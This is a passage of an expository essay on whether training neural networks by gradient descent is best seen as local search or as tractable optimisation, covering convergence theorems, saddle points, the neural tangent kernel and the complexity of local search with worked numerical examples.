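# Is gradient descent on large neural networks a powerful local search or a tractable optimisation procedure?

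## How networks are trained, and the two ways of describing it

Engineers train nearly all modern neural networks, from image classifiers to large language models, by gradient descent. They start with a network whose internal numbers are random, measure its error on some data, and shift all the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. They repeat the last two steps many thousands of times. For today's large networks, no general theorem guarantees that this will produce a good result, but it usually does, on tasks as different as recognising speech and predicting how a protein folds.

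Training is commonly described in two ways. One treats it as a very powerful and general search, but a local one, which improves a candidate network in small steps without comparing it with more distant alternatives. The other treats it as an optimisation problem regular enough for mathematics to guarantee, predict or at least explain the outcome. In practice, when a network fails to learn a task, someone who holds the first view will be slower to conclude that the task could not be learned.

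### From weights to a loss

A neural network is a function that takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list. Ajeya Cotra's *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* works through a tiny example. The first layer takes in three numbers, forms two different weighted sums of them using six weights, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function (one popular choice replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest alone). The second layer does the same to the two results, using four more weights, and outputs two numbers. The ten weights are the network's parameters, and every setting of them gives a different function. The architecture, meaning which sums feed into which, stays fixed as the weights change. Large networks follow the same pattern with many more layers and up to hundreds of billions of parameters.

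To train a network one also needs data and a loss. The loss, L(θ), is a single number that measures how badly the network does on the data when its parameters have the values θ. For a network that predicts house prices, it could be the average squared gap between predicted and actual price. The gradient, ∇L(θ), is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little and the others stayed put. Taken together these slopes give the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the opposite way:

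θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The adaptive methods that practitioners now prefer are more elaborate versions of this update rule.

Calculating the gradient over a whole dataset for every step would take a lot of computation, so in practice each step uses the gradient of the loss on a small random sample, called a minibatch. This gives a noisy estimate of the true gradient that is correct on average but varies randomly with the sample, which is why people call the method *stochastic* gradient descent, or SGD.

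The goal of training is a network that does well on data it hasn't seen. A network with enough parameters can reach a low training loss by memorising its examples, so researchers also measure the loss on data held back from training. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes it as a surprising property of SGD that the solutions it finds do well on unseen data as well as on the training set. A theory therefore has to explain separately why training lowers the loss and why the trained network also does well on unseen data.

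### A loss with two valleys

The difficulty shows up with a single parameter. Suppose the loss is

L(θ) = θ⁴/4 + θ³/3 − θ² + 8/3.

The gradient is then an ordinary derivative, θ³ + θ² − 2θ = θ(θ − 1)(θ + 2), which is zero at three points. The loss has a valley at θ = −2, where it is 0, and a shallower one at θ = 1, where it is 2.25. A hump of height 2.67 at θ = 0 separates them.

Set the learning rate to 0.2 and start at θ = 0.5. The gradient there is 0.5 × (−0.5) × 2.5 = −0.625, so the first step goes to 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. Now start at θ = −0.5 instead. The gradient is (−0.5) × (−1.5) × 1.5 = 1.125, and the first step goes to −0.5 − 0.225 = −0.725. Two more steps of each run give:

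| Step | θ, starting at 0.5 | Loss | θ, starting at −0.5 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 2.474 | −0.500 | 2.391 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 2.396 | −0.725 | 2.083 |
| 2 | 0.748 | 2.325 | −1.044 | 1.495 |
| 3 | 0.852 | 2.279 | −1.452 | 0.649 |

The first run rises slowly to θ = 1 and stays there, with a loss of 2.25, however long it runs. The second ends at θ = −2 with a loss of zero. Both use the same rule, function and learning rate, and you can't tell from the first run's numbers that a lower minimum exists.

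The learning rate can change the outcome too. From θ = 1.5, a learning rate of 0.2 leads to 0.975, inside the shallow valley. A learning rate of 0.6 leads to −0.075, over the hump and onto the slope that runs down to the deep valley. That rate is too large for the parameter to settle at the bottom, so it bounces from side to side. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the learning rate, on losses like this one, as a "tool for exploration".

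*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (Ye, 2026) defines the standard terms. A stationary point is a setting of the parameters where the gradient is zero, so the update rule leaves them unchanged. It is a local minimum if no setting within some small distance has a lower loss, and a global minimum if no setting anywhere does. In the example, θ = 1 is a local minimum, θ = −2 is the global minimum, and θ = 0 is a local maximum. With two or more parameters there are also saddle points, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others, like the middle of a mountain pass.

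A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. The example is not convex, because the line between the bottoms of its two valleys passes θ = 0 at a height of 1.5, well under the hump. Convexity matters because in a convex problem every local minimum is global. If there were a lower point somewhere else, the straight line from the local minimum to that point would slope downhill from the start. The graph can't rise above that line, so there would be lower points right next to the supposed minimum.

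Some familiar statistical methods have convex losses. One is linear regression, which fits a straight line or plane to data. A formula gives its best parameters, and Cotra points out that the method needs no search in the ordinary sense. Logistic regression, its counterpart for yes-or-no questions, also has a convex loss, and Ye shows that any stationary point of that loss is a global minimum.

The loss is generally no longer convex once a neural network has a hidden layer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists a network's many equivalent parameterisations as one source of difficulty, and the ten-weight network shows why they rule out convexity. Swapping its two hidden sums, along with all the weights attached to them, leaves the function unchanged, and therefore the loss. If the loss were convex, the point halfway between a good setting of the weights and its swapped version would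 have to be at least as good. But at that point the two hidden sums have identical weights and compute the same thing, so the network in effect has only one hidden sum and does worse on any task that needs two.

### Two descriptions of the same procedure

Cotra gives the clearest statement of the search picture, introducing machine learning as a way of searching over programs. A programmer would ordinarily write the instructions for playing noughts and crosses, but in machine learning they specify a space of possible strategies, a way to score them, and a procedure for searching the space. The crudest procedure is to try every strategy. Local search takes less computation. It starts with a random strategy, tries small changes until one does better, and repeats. Cotra calls SGD "a form of local search", with one large improvement. With billions of parameters, trying enough random changes would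 take too much computation, so SGD uses the gradient to calculate the most helpful small change, as if one "got to try every possible direction at once".

Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, had already used similar language in his 2017 essay "Software 2.0". dmurfet's *Spaces of programs and synthesis* (2018), a short survey of such ideas, reproduces the central passage. In it, the programmer describes the desired behaviour, for instance with a dataset of inputs and outputs, and uses computing power to search for a program that fits. With neural networks the search covers only "a continuous subset of the program space", where, "somewhat surprisingly", gradient descent makes it efficient. Because this subset is continuous, there is a meaningful distance between two settings of a network's weights. In ordinary code, changing one character can break a program, so there is little sense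 in which one program is near another. Karpathy still describes training this way. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he writes that "we search the program space via gradient descent", and adds that this works best on tasks where a computer can check the result.

The strongest recent statement of the other side is *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026). They start from the fact that researchers know the architecture, data, loss and update rule exactly, and can record every weight at every step. The obstacle in their view is complexity, and physics has dealt with complex systems before. They expect a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory that predicts the measurable quantities of a training run, and argue that pieces of it already exist.

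This is a claim about prediction and explanation. The claim that training is tractable in the strict sense is stronger. It means that, for every problem in a stated class, the method is guaranteed to reach a stated accuracy in a feasible number of steps. Simon and colleagues don't claim this for real networks. They say that networks train and generalise better than classical theory can guarantee, and they prefer accurate predictions of the average case to rigorous bounds on the worst case. So a person can reject the view of training as a search without believing that it comes with such a guarantee.

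"Local search" describes a method and "tractable optimisation" a class of problems, so both terms can apply to the same training run. Gradient descent on a linear regression is a local search by any ordinary definition, yet with a suitably small learning rate it provably approaches the best answer. As *From Approximation to Emergence* observes, training a network uses the same rule as the convex case, but without the geometry that made the rule reliable. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much of that reliability remains on the losses of real networks. *Optimization for deep learning* (2022) describes these as "surely not the worst non-convex optimization problems", but not the best either, and notes that they need careful tuning.

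### The local-search view as an argument

Cotra and Karpathy both compare training to local search to explain what training is, not to defend the local search view against a rival. As an argument, the local search view has four premises, and different people hold different parts of it.

1. No guarantee covers the training of real networks.
2. Gradient descent nevertheless finds good solutions to a very wide range of problems, because of good architectures and fast hardware.
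3. What it finds can be explained only coarsely.
4. A failed run is therefore weak evidence about what the search can reach.

The first premise is largely undisputed. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) states that classical theory for non-convex problems typically guarantees only convergence to a stationary point. In the example above, convergence to θ = 1 would satisfy such a theorem. Stronger results exist for certain idealised networks, and the disagreement is over how closely those networks resemble real ones. The premise concerns the theorems available now, so a new proof could overturn it.

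One can accept the second premise's claim that networks succeed at a wide range of tasks and still doubt that architecture and hardware explain this success. The range is hard to dispute, since Cotra's list of successes runs from vision and language to motor control, real-time games and protein folding. O'Reilly's *The hard thing about deep learning* describes practitioners who ignore the theorems about worst-case difficulty and "run as many iterations of gradient descent as time allows", helped by engineering tricks and more machines. That account is plausible but incomplete. Losses with a huge number of parameters may be easier to descend than small examples suggest. Images, sound and text may also share a structure that networks can exploit, in which case the success is partly due to the data. Simon and colleagues take both possibilities seriously.

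The two sides disagree less about the third premise than it seems. Simon and colleagues say that their theory will mainly describe "coarse aggregate statistics", and that tracking individual parameters in practical systems "seems all but hopeless". They don't regard this as a defect, since the gas laws are no worse for ignoring individual molecules. But they would dispute the word "only", because they expect the finer detail to come from mechanistic interpretability, a separate line of research that takes trained networks apart to find the algorithms inside. Whether a coarse explanation is enough depends on the question. For example, a formula that predicts the loss of next year's model to two decimal places may not show whether that model can do long division.

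The fourth premise is really a conclusion, and it is the hardest to attribute to anyone. The nearest support comes from Karpathy's *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, which warns that "neural net training fails silently". A mistake in training code may make the network somewhat worse without producing the error message that a mistake in ordinary code often would. Results also depend on the starting point and learning rate, so a disappointing one has several possible causes. There may be no setting of the weights that works, or there may be one that gradient descent has almost no chance of finding, a possibility that Cotra raises for very demanding tasks. It is also possible that a second attempt would have worked. Someone who had seen only the run from θ = 0.5 might well report that 2.25 was the lowest value that loss could reach.

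These premises depend on each other less than the word "therefore" implies. A theorem could guarantee that training reaches zero loss without determining which of the many zero-loss networks it reaches, so the first premise could be false and the third true. The fourth doesn't depend on the first, because a large enough learning rate will ruin training even for a logistic regression, which is convex. Someone could also accept the first three premises and reject the fourth. If a recipe has worked on hundreds of similar tasks, across many seeds, and then fails repeatedly on a new one, the failure is evidence about the new task even though no theorem covers any of the runs.

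## What a guarantee for training would be, and which ones exist

Proving that training is tractable in the strict sense would require a theorem that covers the losses of real networks. The many existing theorems about gradient descent differ in how much they assume about the loss and in what counts as success. Success can mean reaching the lowest possible loss, a local minimum, or merely a point where the gradient is close to zero.

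### Convex losses and stationary points

Nearly all of these theorems assume a smooth loss, meaning one whose gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. β is then an upper limit on the curvature, and a learning rate of 1/β or less is small enough to prevent overshooting. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard result for smooth, convex losses. With a learning rate slightly below 1/β, the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss is at most proportional to 1/T after T steps. Shrinking the gap tenfold may take ten times as many steps, but the loss always approaches its lowest possible value.

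Now drop convexity and keep smoothness. The loss at a new point θ′ can't exceed what the slope at θ predicts plus the most that the curvature could add:

L(θ′) ≤ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (β/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. A gradient step with learning rate 1/β moves the parameters by −∇L(θ)/β. Put that into the inequality, and the middle term becomes −‖∇L(θ)‖²/β while the last becomes half as large with the opposite sign. What remains is the descent lemma:

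L(θ′) ≤ L(θ) − ‖∇L(θ)‖²/(2β)

So every step lowers the loss by an amount that depends on the length of the gradient. If the gradient stays longer than a small number ε for T steps, the loss falls by at least Tε²/(2β). The loss can't fall by more than the gap between its starting value L(θ₀) and its lowest possible value L*, so T can't be larger than 2β(L(θ₀) − L*)/ε². Gradient descent therefore reaches a nearly stationary point within about 1/ε² steps. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the count rises to about 1/ε⁴ when each step uses a noisy minibatch gradient.

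The two-valley loss from the previous section shows how weak this guarantee is. Its curvature between the valleys never exceeds 6. For a run that starts at θ = 0.5 with a learning rate of 1/6, the formula gives a limit of about 297,000 steps for bringing the gradient below 0.01. The run actually takes ten steps, which bring it almost to the bottom of the shallower valley. The limit is far too high to be a useful guide to the training time, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the quality of the result.

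### Getting past saddle points

A gradient near zero could also mean that the run is close to a saddle point. Recht's slides *What's so hard about optimizing deep networks?* use a simple example to show why the run would be unlikely to stay there. Let the loss be half the sum of aᵢθᵢ², where aᵢ is the curvature in direction i. The slope in that direction is aᵢθᵢ, so each step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the saddle in that direction by 1 − ηaᵢ.

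Suppose a saddle has curvature 0.1 in one direction and −0.1 in another, and the learning rate is 1. Each step multiplies the distance from the saddle by 0.9 in the upward-curving direction and by 1.1 in the downward-curving one. A run that starts a millionth of a unit from the saddle in the downward-curving direction will be one unit away after about 145 steps, because 1.1¹⁴⁵ is about a million. The run converges to the saddle only if its initial displacement in that direction is exactly zero, which has probability zero for a random start.

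Lee and colleagues turned this into a general theorem. They define a strict saddle as a stationary point, possibly a local maximum, where the loss curves downward in at least one direction. Gradient descent converges to a given strict saddle with probability zero if the loss is smooth and twice continuously differentiable, the learning rate is below 1/β, and the starting point is drawn from a continuous probability distribution. Close to the saddle, the starting points that lead into it lie on a surface of lower dimension than the whole space, so they take up no volume. Points further away might still land on that surface later, so Lee and colleagues run the steps backwards to show that these points take up no volume either. At such a small learning rate, two different points never move to the same place, and a backward step turns a set without volume into another set without volume.

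The backward argument fails if the learning rate is too large. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2025) give an example in *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks*. The loss is θ² when θ is below −2 or above 2, and θ⁴/2 − 3θ² + 8 in between. With a learning rate of 0.5, a single step takes any point outside the middle section to zero. For example, a run that starts at 3 moves to 3 − 0.5 × 6 = 0. Zero is a local maximum, where the gradient vanishes, so a large share of random starts get stuck there.

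They also point out that real networks violate the smoothness assumption, for example deep networks that use ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero) and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Their own theorem establishes the backward step without assuming smoothness. For networks built from fully connected, convolutional or attention layers, at almost every learning rate, a step of gradient descent, stochastic or not, causes no collapse of this kind. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2016) had already extended the original theorem to saddle points that form continuous curves or surfaces, and *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (Lee, Panageas and colleagues, 2017) had extended it to other methods that rely on gradients.

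Not all saddles are strict, though. For example, a chain of three weights might have the output w₁w₂w₃x. If all three weights are zero, changing one or two of them leaves the output at zero, so the loss has no slope or curvature in any direction at that point. The loss may still fall if all three weights change together. Recht argues that this sort of flatness is what really makes optimisation hard, and in the worst case even deciding whether such a point is a minimum is intractable.

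Gradient descent can take a very long time to escape saddle points. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Jin and colleagues, 2017) constructs a smooth loss in d dimensions where a run passes close to d saddle points in turn before it reaches a minimum. The run comes closer to each saddle point than to the last, so each escape takes longer than the previous one by a constant factor. If that factor were 2, escaping the fiftieth saddle point would take about 560 trillion times as long as escaping the first. The run does eventually escape, as the theorem of Lee and colleagues guarantees, but the number of steps grows exponentially with d.

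Perturbed gradient descent fixes this by adding a small random displacement whenever the gradient is small and it hasn't added one recently. On the same loss, it takes about the same time to escape each saddle. In general, it finds an approximate local minimum in about 1/ε² steps, times a factor that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of parameters. SGD's own noise may not replace the added displacement, because earlier proofs needed noise that pushes in every direction, and Lee and colleagues warn that the noise from sampling examples often doesn't.

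### When every local minimum is good

Reaching a local minimum is useful only if the loss there is low. If a problem has no local minima except global ones, and all its saddles are strict, then a method that escapes saddles will find a global minimum. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the simplest example, (vw − 1)². This is the loss of a network with two weights in a row, trained to map the input 1 to the output 1. Its gradient is zero along the curve vw = 1, where the loss is zero, and at v = w = 0, where the loss is 1. Near v = w = 0 the loss is roughly 1 − 2vw, which falls when both weights increase together, so that point is a strict saddle. The loss isn't convex, but gradient descent from a random start with a small enough learning rate almost surely brings it to zero.

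Matrix completion is a practical example with the same structure. Given a table of film ratings with most entries missing, we assume that a few hidden factors explain people's tastes, write the table as a product of two thin matrices, and fit these to the known entries. Du and colleagues list it among the problems for which researchers have proved both properties, along with phase retrieval (recovering a signal from measurements that lose its phase) and several other matrix and tensor problems. These proofs rest on assumptions about the data. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018), a survey, notes that even for these problems almost-sure convergence can be slow.

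Choromanska and colleagues argued in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014) that large neural networks have many local minima but hardly any with a loss much worse than the best. They drew on the physics of spin glasses, which are systems of many magnetic spins with random interactions. The energy of the model they used is a random polynomial whose stationary points are well understood. The lowest ones lie in a narrow band just above the global minimum. At the bottom of the band there are only local minima. Further up there are also saddles with one downward direction, then saddles with two, and so on. The chance of finding such points outside the band shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. The conclusion about large networks follows if their losses look like this.

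The weak point is the assumption that a network's loss behaves like a spin-glass energy. To derive this, Choromanska and colleagues had to assume away the effect of the ReLUs, which Sun and colleagues call "somewhat unrealistic" because it essentially leaves a linear network. They also had to assume that the coefficients of the polynomial are random, whereas in a real network they come from the data. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) describes the result only as a suggestion, backed by numerical evidence, that the picture holds qualitatively for large networks.

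Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, reached a related view from random matrix theory, statistical physics and experiments. A stationary point is a minimum only if the loss curves upward in every direction. If a coin toss decided the curvature in each direction, only about one in a billion stationary points in 30 dimensions would be a minimum. Real curvatures aren't independent coin tosses, but this crude argument shows why saddles might outnumber minima. Dauphin and colleagues argue that saddles are the main obstacle to training, because they sit on plateaus of high loss where progress is so slow that a run seems to have reached a local minimum. Sun and colleagues still consider it an open question whether saddles or local minima cause more trouble.

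People often call these ideas the landscape conjecture. The literal claim that networks have no bad local minima is false, since mathematicians have constructed counterexamples even for arbitrarily wide networks. It holds for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between their layers, but these can only compute what a single layer could. Sun and colleagues report a weaker property for nonlinear networks. If the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, then under mild conditions no bad region is surrounded on all sides by higher loss. There may still be bad plateaus, and gradient descent may not find the path out of them that avoids increasing the loss.

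### A condition that gives speed as well

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which goes back to 1963, guarantees both a good result and a fast one. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, state it as follows, for some positive number μ and all θ:

½‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μ(L(θ) − L*)

This means that the gradient can only be short where the loss is close to its lowest value. By the descent lemma, a step with learning rate 1/β lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L(θ)‖²/(2β), and by the condition this is at least (μ/β)(L(θ) − L*). Every step therefore removes at least a fraction μ/β of the remaining excess loss, and after k steps

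L(θₖ) − L* ≤ (1 − μ/β)ᵏ (L(θ₀) − L*).

If μ/β is 0.01, each step shrinks the excess by at least 1%. Since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01, about 460 steps cut the excess at least a hundredfold, and another 460 do the same again. Mathematicians call this linear convergence, although the excess falls exponentially.

The proof does not use convexity. Karimi and colleagues give the example θ² + 3 sin²θ, which satisfies the condition with μ = 1/32. The function's curvature ranges from −4 to 8, so it is not convex, but gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/8 cuts the excess loss a hundredfold in at most about 1,180 steps from any starting point.

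With minibatches and a constant learning rate, the excess loss falls exponentially on average, but only down to a floor proportional to the learning rate. Lowering the learning rate over time removes the floor, but the excess loss then falls only as 1/k, where k is the number of steps. Recht mentions an exception, important for large networks, where some setting of the parameters makes the gradient zero on every example. The noise disappears at that setting, so a constant learning rate is enough.

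As Karimi and colleagues point out, typical deep networks don't satisfy the condition everywhere, because it would make every stationary point a global minimum. The loss with two valleys violates the condition at θ = 1, where the gradient is zero and the excess is 2.25. But the proof only uses the inequality at the points the run visits, so it would be enough to show that a network satisfies it along the path from a typical starting point.

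### Very wide networks

For very wide networks, mathematicians have shown exactly this. Take a network with a single output and n training examples, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. For each example, compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to all the parameters. The inner product of two of these gradients measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on the other. The n × n table of all these inner products is the neural tangent kernel, K. If r is the list of errors and the steps are very small, the errors change according to

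dr/dt = −Kr.

Suppose there are two examples, and K has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. The average of their errors then decays at rate 3, and the difference between their errors at rate 1. In general, the slowest rate is the smallest eigenvalue of K, λ. The squared length of the loss gradient is rᵀKr, which is at least λ‖r‖². So if λ stays above some positive number during training, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition holds along the path, with that number as μ and zero as the lowest loss.

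A wide network with distinct examples typically has a positive λ at a random starting point. Width also keeps K nearly constant during training. Suppose the output is a sum over m hidden units, each scaled by 1/√m. If every unit shifts its value by 1/√m in the helpful direction, each changes the output by 1/m, and together they change it by 1. With 10,000 units, each has to shift by only 0.01, and with a million units, by only 0.001. The network can therefore fit its data before any unit, or the kernel computed from the units, has changed much.

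The same arithmetic shows what is wrong with this account of real training. The values of the hidden units are the network's features, meaning the properties of the input that its output depends on. If they barely change, the network is finding a good combination of its initial random features rather than learning new ones. This is essentially linear regression, a convex problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that theorems of this type may explain why wide networks converge without explaining how networks learn features.

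Some theorems also require extremely wide networks. *Gradient Flow Convergence Guarantee for General Neural Network Architectures* (Jakhmola, 2025) compares a dozen earlier theorems. One well-known result for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer requires a width of order n⁶, where n is the number of training examples, or about 10¹⁸ units for 1,000 examples. Others require a width of only about n, but usually restrict the architecture or the activation function.

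### A 2025 theorem for general architectures

Jakhmola's own theorem seems to remove nearly all of these restrictions. He claims that the training loss decays exponentially, with probability 1, for almost any architecture, so that "training procedures need not be a gamble". The theorem requires only that the network have at least nM parameters, where M is the number of outputs, and that the starting weights and the inputs come from continuous distributions. The layers can be any polynomial functions, with piecewise polynomial activation functions between them, and he extends the result to ReLU and sigmoid by taking limits.

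The proof again uses the kernel K. Jakhmola argues that K has a zero eigenvalue only on a set of parameters with zero volume, and that training almost never enters this set. Over any fixed time interval from 0 to T, K's smallest eigenvalue then has a positive minimum λ₀, and the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−2λ₀t).

But λ₀ depends on T. The proof allows it to shrink towards zero as T grows, and then the loss can stall. For example, a model with one parameter θ and output (θ³ − 3θ)x, trained on one example with x = 1 and a target of 3, meets the theorem's requirements and has zero loss at θ ≈ 2.10. If training starts at θ = 0, the output is 0 and the loss is 4.5. Training raises the output by lowering θ towards −1, where the output has a local peak of 2 and the loss is 0.5. The kernel, (3θ² − 3)², is positive at every finite time, so the theorem's inequality holds for every T, yet the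 loss never gets below 0.5. The same happens from every starting point below 1 except −1 itself, where training is already stuck. The theorem therefore doesn't establish convergence to a global minimum, although Jakhmola describes it as doing so.

The extension to ReLU has a more basic problem. Consider a single unit with output v·max(0, wx), where x is positive and w starts negative. The output stays zero under any small change to either weight, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent never changes the loss. If the initial weights are drawn from a symmetric distribution, w starts negative half the time. Sun and colleagues had included this unit among their examples of networks with bad local minima. Jakhmola approximates ReLU by functions that multiply negative inputs by a small slope, but for this unit the kernel shrinks with the square of the slope, so no positive convergence rate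 remains as the slope goes to zero.

Even with both problems repaired, the theorem would apply only to an idealised kind of training. It assumes gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, as Jakhmola acknowledges. His experiments approximate this with a learning rate of 0.00001, whereas practical learning rates are often too large even for the descent lemma. The theorem also requires the loss to be the squared error on a fixed set of examples that the network sees throughout training. It doesn't cover performance on unseen data, and the experiments couldn't have tested this because they use random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them.

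### Training on text

Most language models are transformers, networks built around attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text. Developers train them to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, typically with a cross-entropy loss, an adaptive optimiser and text that the model mostly sees only once. Jakhmola's theorem doesn't cover this case, both because attention uses exponentials instead of polynomials and because the models have too few parameters for the amount of text they train on. If every prediction counts as an example and every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 as an output, a model with 100 billion parameters would have enough parameters for 2 million predictions, or about fifteen novels' worth of text.

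If training uses each piece of text only once and every minibatch is a fresh sample, the minibatch gradient equals, on average, the gradient of the loss on unseen text. The 1/ε⁴ result for SGD then applies to unseen text, provided that the loss is smooth enough, but it guarantees only a nearly stationary point. The theorems that guarantee a low loss require a fixed dataset and a network that can fit every example in it, which isn't possible for text because the same opening words can continue in many ways. Nobody knows the lowest loss that a given transformer could reach on text, so even a proof that training always reaches it would not establish how good the resulting model is.

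None of these theorems gives a figure for the loss a transformer will reach after one pass over its data, with the optimisers and learning rates developers use and with features that change during training. They also don't establish which abilities the model will have at that loss.

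## What local search means, and how hard it is in the worst case

The theorems in the previous section assume that the loss has helpful properties, and nobody has shown that the losses of large networks have them. Results in complexity theory don't assume these properties and concern the worst loss or dataset that anyone could construct. They apply to training only as far as training matches an exact definition of local search.

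A local search has a set of candidates and an objective that scores them. Each candidate has a neighbourhood, which contains the candidates that one small change to it can produce. The search repeatedly moves to a neighbour with a better score (an improving move) until it reaches a local optimum, which is a candidate with no better neighbour.

### A round trip through five cities

The travelling-salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. According to *Closing All-Exp Gaps in Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026), the oldest and simplest local search for it is 2-opt, which Croes studied in 1958. The candidates are round trips, and the objective is their length. A 2-opt move removes two roads from the trip and joins the two remaining pieces the other way round.

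Four cities lie at the corners of a rectangle 24 km wide and 14 km high, with A at the bottom left, B at the bottom right, C at the top right and D at the top left. A fifth city, E, lies midway between the left and right sides, 5 km above the bottom edge. The trip A–C–B–E–D–A is 83.8 km long. Replacing the roads AC and BE with AB and CE gives A–B–C–E–D–A, which is 82 km long. All five neighbours of this trip are longer, so the search stops.

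A different first move, replacing AC and DE with AE and CD, would have given A–E–B–C–D–A, which at 78 km is the shortest trip. Reaching it from the 82 km trip requires changing three roads at once, and 2-opt changes only two. Whether a candidate is a local optimum therefore depends on the neighbourhood as well as the objective. A search that also tried three-road changes would not get stuck at 82 km, but it would have more neighbours to check at every step.

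### Gradient descent as a local search

The parts correspond as follows:

| Part | 2-opt | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | A round trip | A setting of all the parameters |
| Objective | Length | Loss |
| Neighbourhood | Trips that differ by one two-road swap | Settings within a small distance |
| Improving move | A swap that shortens the trip | A step against the gradient that lowers the loss |
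| Local optimum | No swap shortens the trip | No small change lowers the loss |

Hollender and Zampetakis (2023) use this correspondence in a proof in *The Computational Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Non-Convex Optimization*, where the gradient step proposes a neighbour and the loss scores it. This works because they assume a smooth loss, an exact gradient and a small learning rate, so the descent lemma guarantees that each step lowers the loss.

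Real training matches the definition less well. A setting of the weights has infinitely many neighbours, and gradient descent calculates one of them without checking the rest. It can stop at a saddle point, so stopping doesn't show that it has reached a local optimum, whereas 2-opt can confirm this by checking every neighbour.

2-opt also never accepts a longer trip, whereas a training step may raise the loss because the learning rate is large or the minibatch gave a misleading gradient. Many methods that people call local search also allow steps that make things worse. Simulated annealing, for example, deliberately accepts some worse candidates to avoid getting stuck. A proof that relies on every step being an improvement doesn't automatically cover methods that accept worse steps.

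### What counts as a search

People disagree about what "search" means. The 2022 forum post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, which is about whether trained networks carry out searches of their own, reserves the word for processes that evaluate a number of candidates before returning the best. Gradient descent is one of its central examples, and a thermostat is its main counterexample. In the comments, John Wentworth defines a search as a method that takes any objective from a broad class and returns something that scores well on it. He also counts gradient descent as search, but his reason is that it works on so many objectives, and he says very little of its work consists of directly evaluating alternatives.

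Their test case is Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves a system of linear equations by direct calculation. The post's author objects that Wentworth's definition would count this as a search, which the author finds strange. Another commenter worries that the definition would also cover lookup tables. Wentworth replies that the definition excludes methods that only work on a small number of problems.

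The choice of definition matters when people draw conclusions from the word "search". On the first definition, solving a linear regression by gradient descent is a search and solving it by formula isn't, although the problem and the answer are the same. So calling a method a search doesn't indicate how hard the problem is. A run of a million steps visits a million settings, but each is a small step from the last and the run usually keeps only the final one, so it hasn't compared a million alternatives, as the word can suggest. A failed run is therefore poor evidence about settings far from its path. This conclusion depends on the search being local and holds on either definition. Wentworth's definition adds a claim about generality, which needs separate evidence.

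### Why a local optimum can be hard to find

Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The hardest of these are the NP-complete problems. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would yield one for every problem in NP, and most researchers expect none exists.

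Finding a local optimum is different, because one always exists. If there are finitely many candidates and every move improves the score, the search can't return to an earlier candidate, so it must eventually stop at a local optimum. The class PLS (polynomial local search) contains problems of this kind. *Memetic Algorithms* (2011) explains that membership in PLS means each step of the search takes only polynomial time.

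The number of steps may still be enormous. If it takes 100 bits to describe a candidate, there are about 10³⁰ candidates, and a search could pass through a large share of them. *Closing All-Exp Gaps* proves that, for 2-opt, infinitely many instances have a starting trip from which every sequence of improving moves to a local optimum is exponentially long. *Worst Case and Probabilistic Analysis of the 2-Opt Algorithm for the TSP* (2023) had shown only that the search can take exponentially many steps under a particular rule for choosing among the improving moves, which left open whether a better rule could help.

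The hardest problems in PLS are called PLS-complete. Unless all of PLS can be solved in polynomial time, which seems unlikely, no algorithm can always find a local optimum of such a problem quickly, even if it jumps freely around the space.

A local search can take exponentially long only if its objective can take very many different values. Suppose we want to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. If all links count equally, each improving move gains at least one link, so with 5,000 links the search ends after at most 5,000 moves. If the links have weights of very different sizes, the gains can be tiny, and the problem is PLS-complete. Kobayashi, Kurita and Yamaguchi note in *Finding One Local Optimum Is Easy* (2025) that this contrast is typical, and prove that finding two different local optima is NP-hard (at least as hard as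 the NP-complete problems) even when all links count equally.

### The complexity of gradient descent

Gradient descent on a smooth loss has the same feature. The previous section gave a limit of about 1/ε² steps to bring the gradient below ε, and this limit grows a hundredfold with each extra decimal place of precision.

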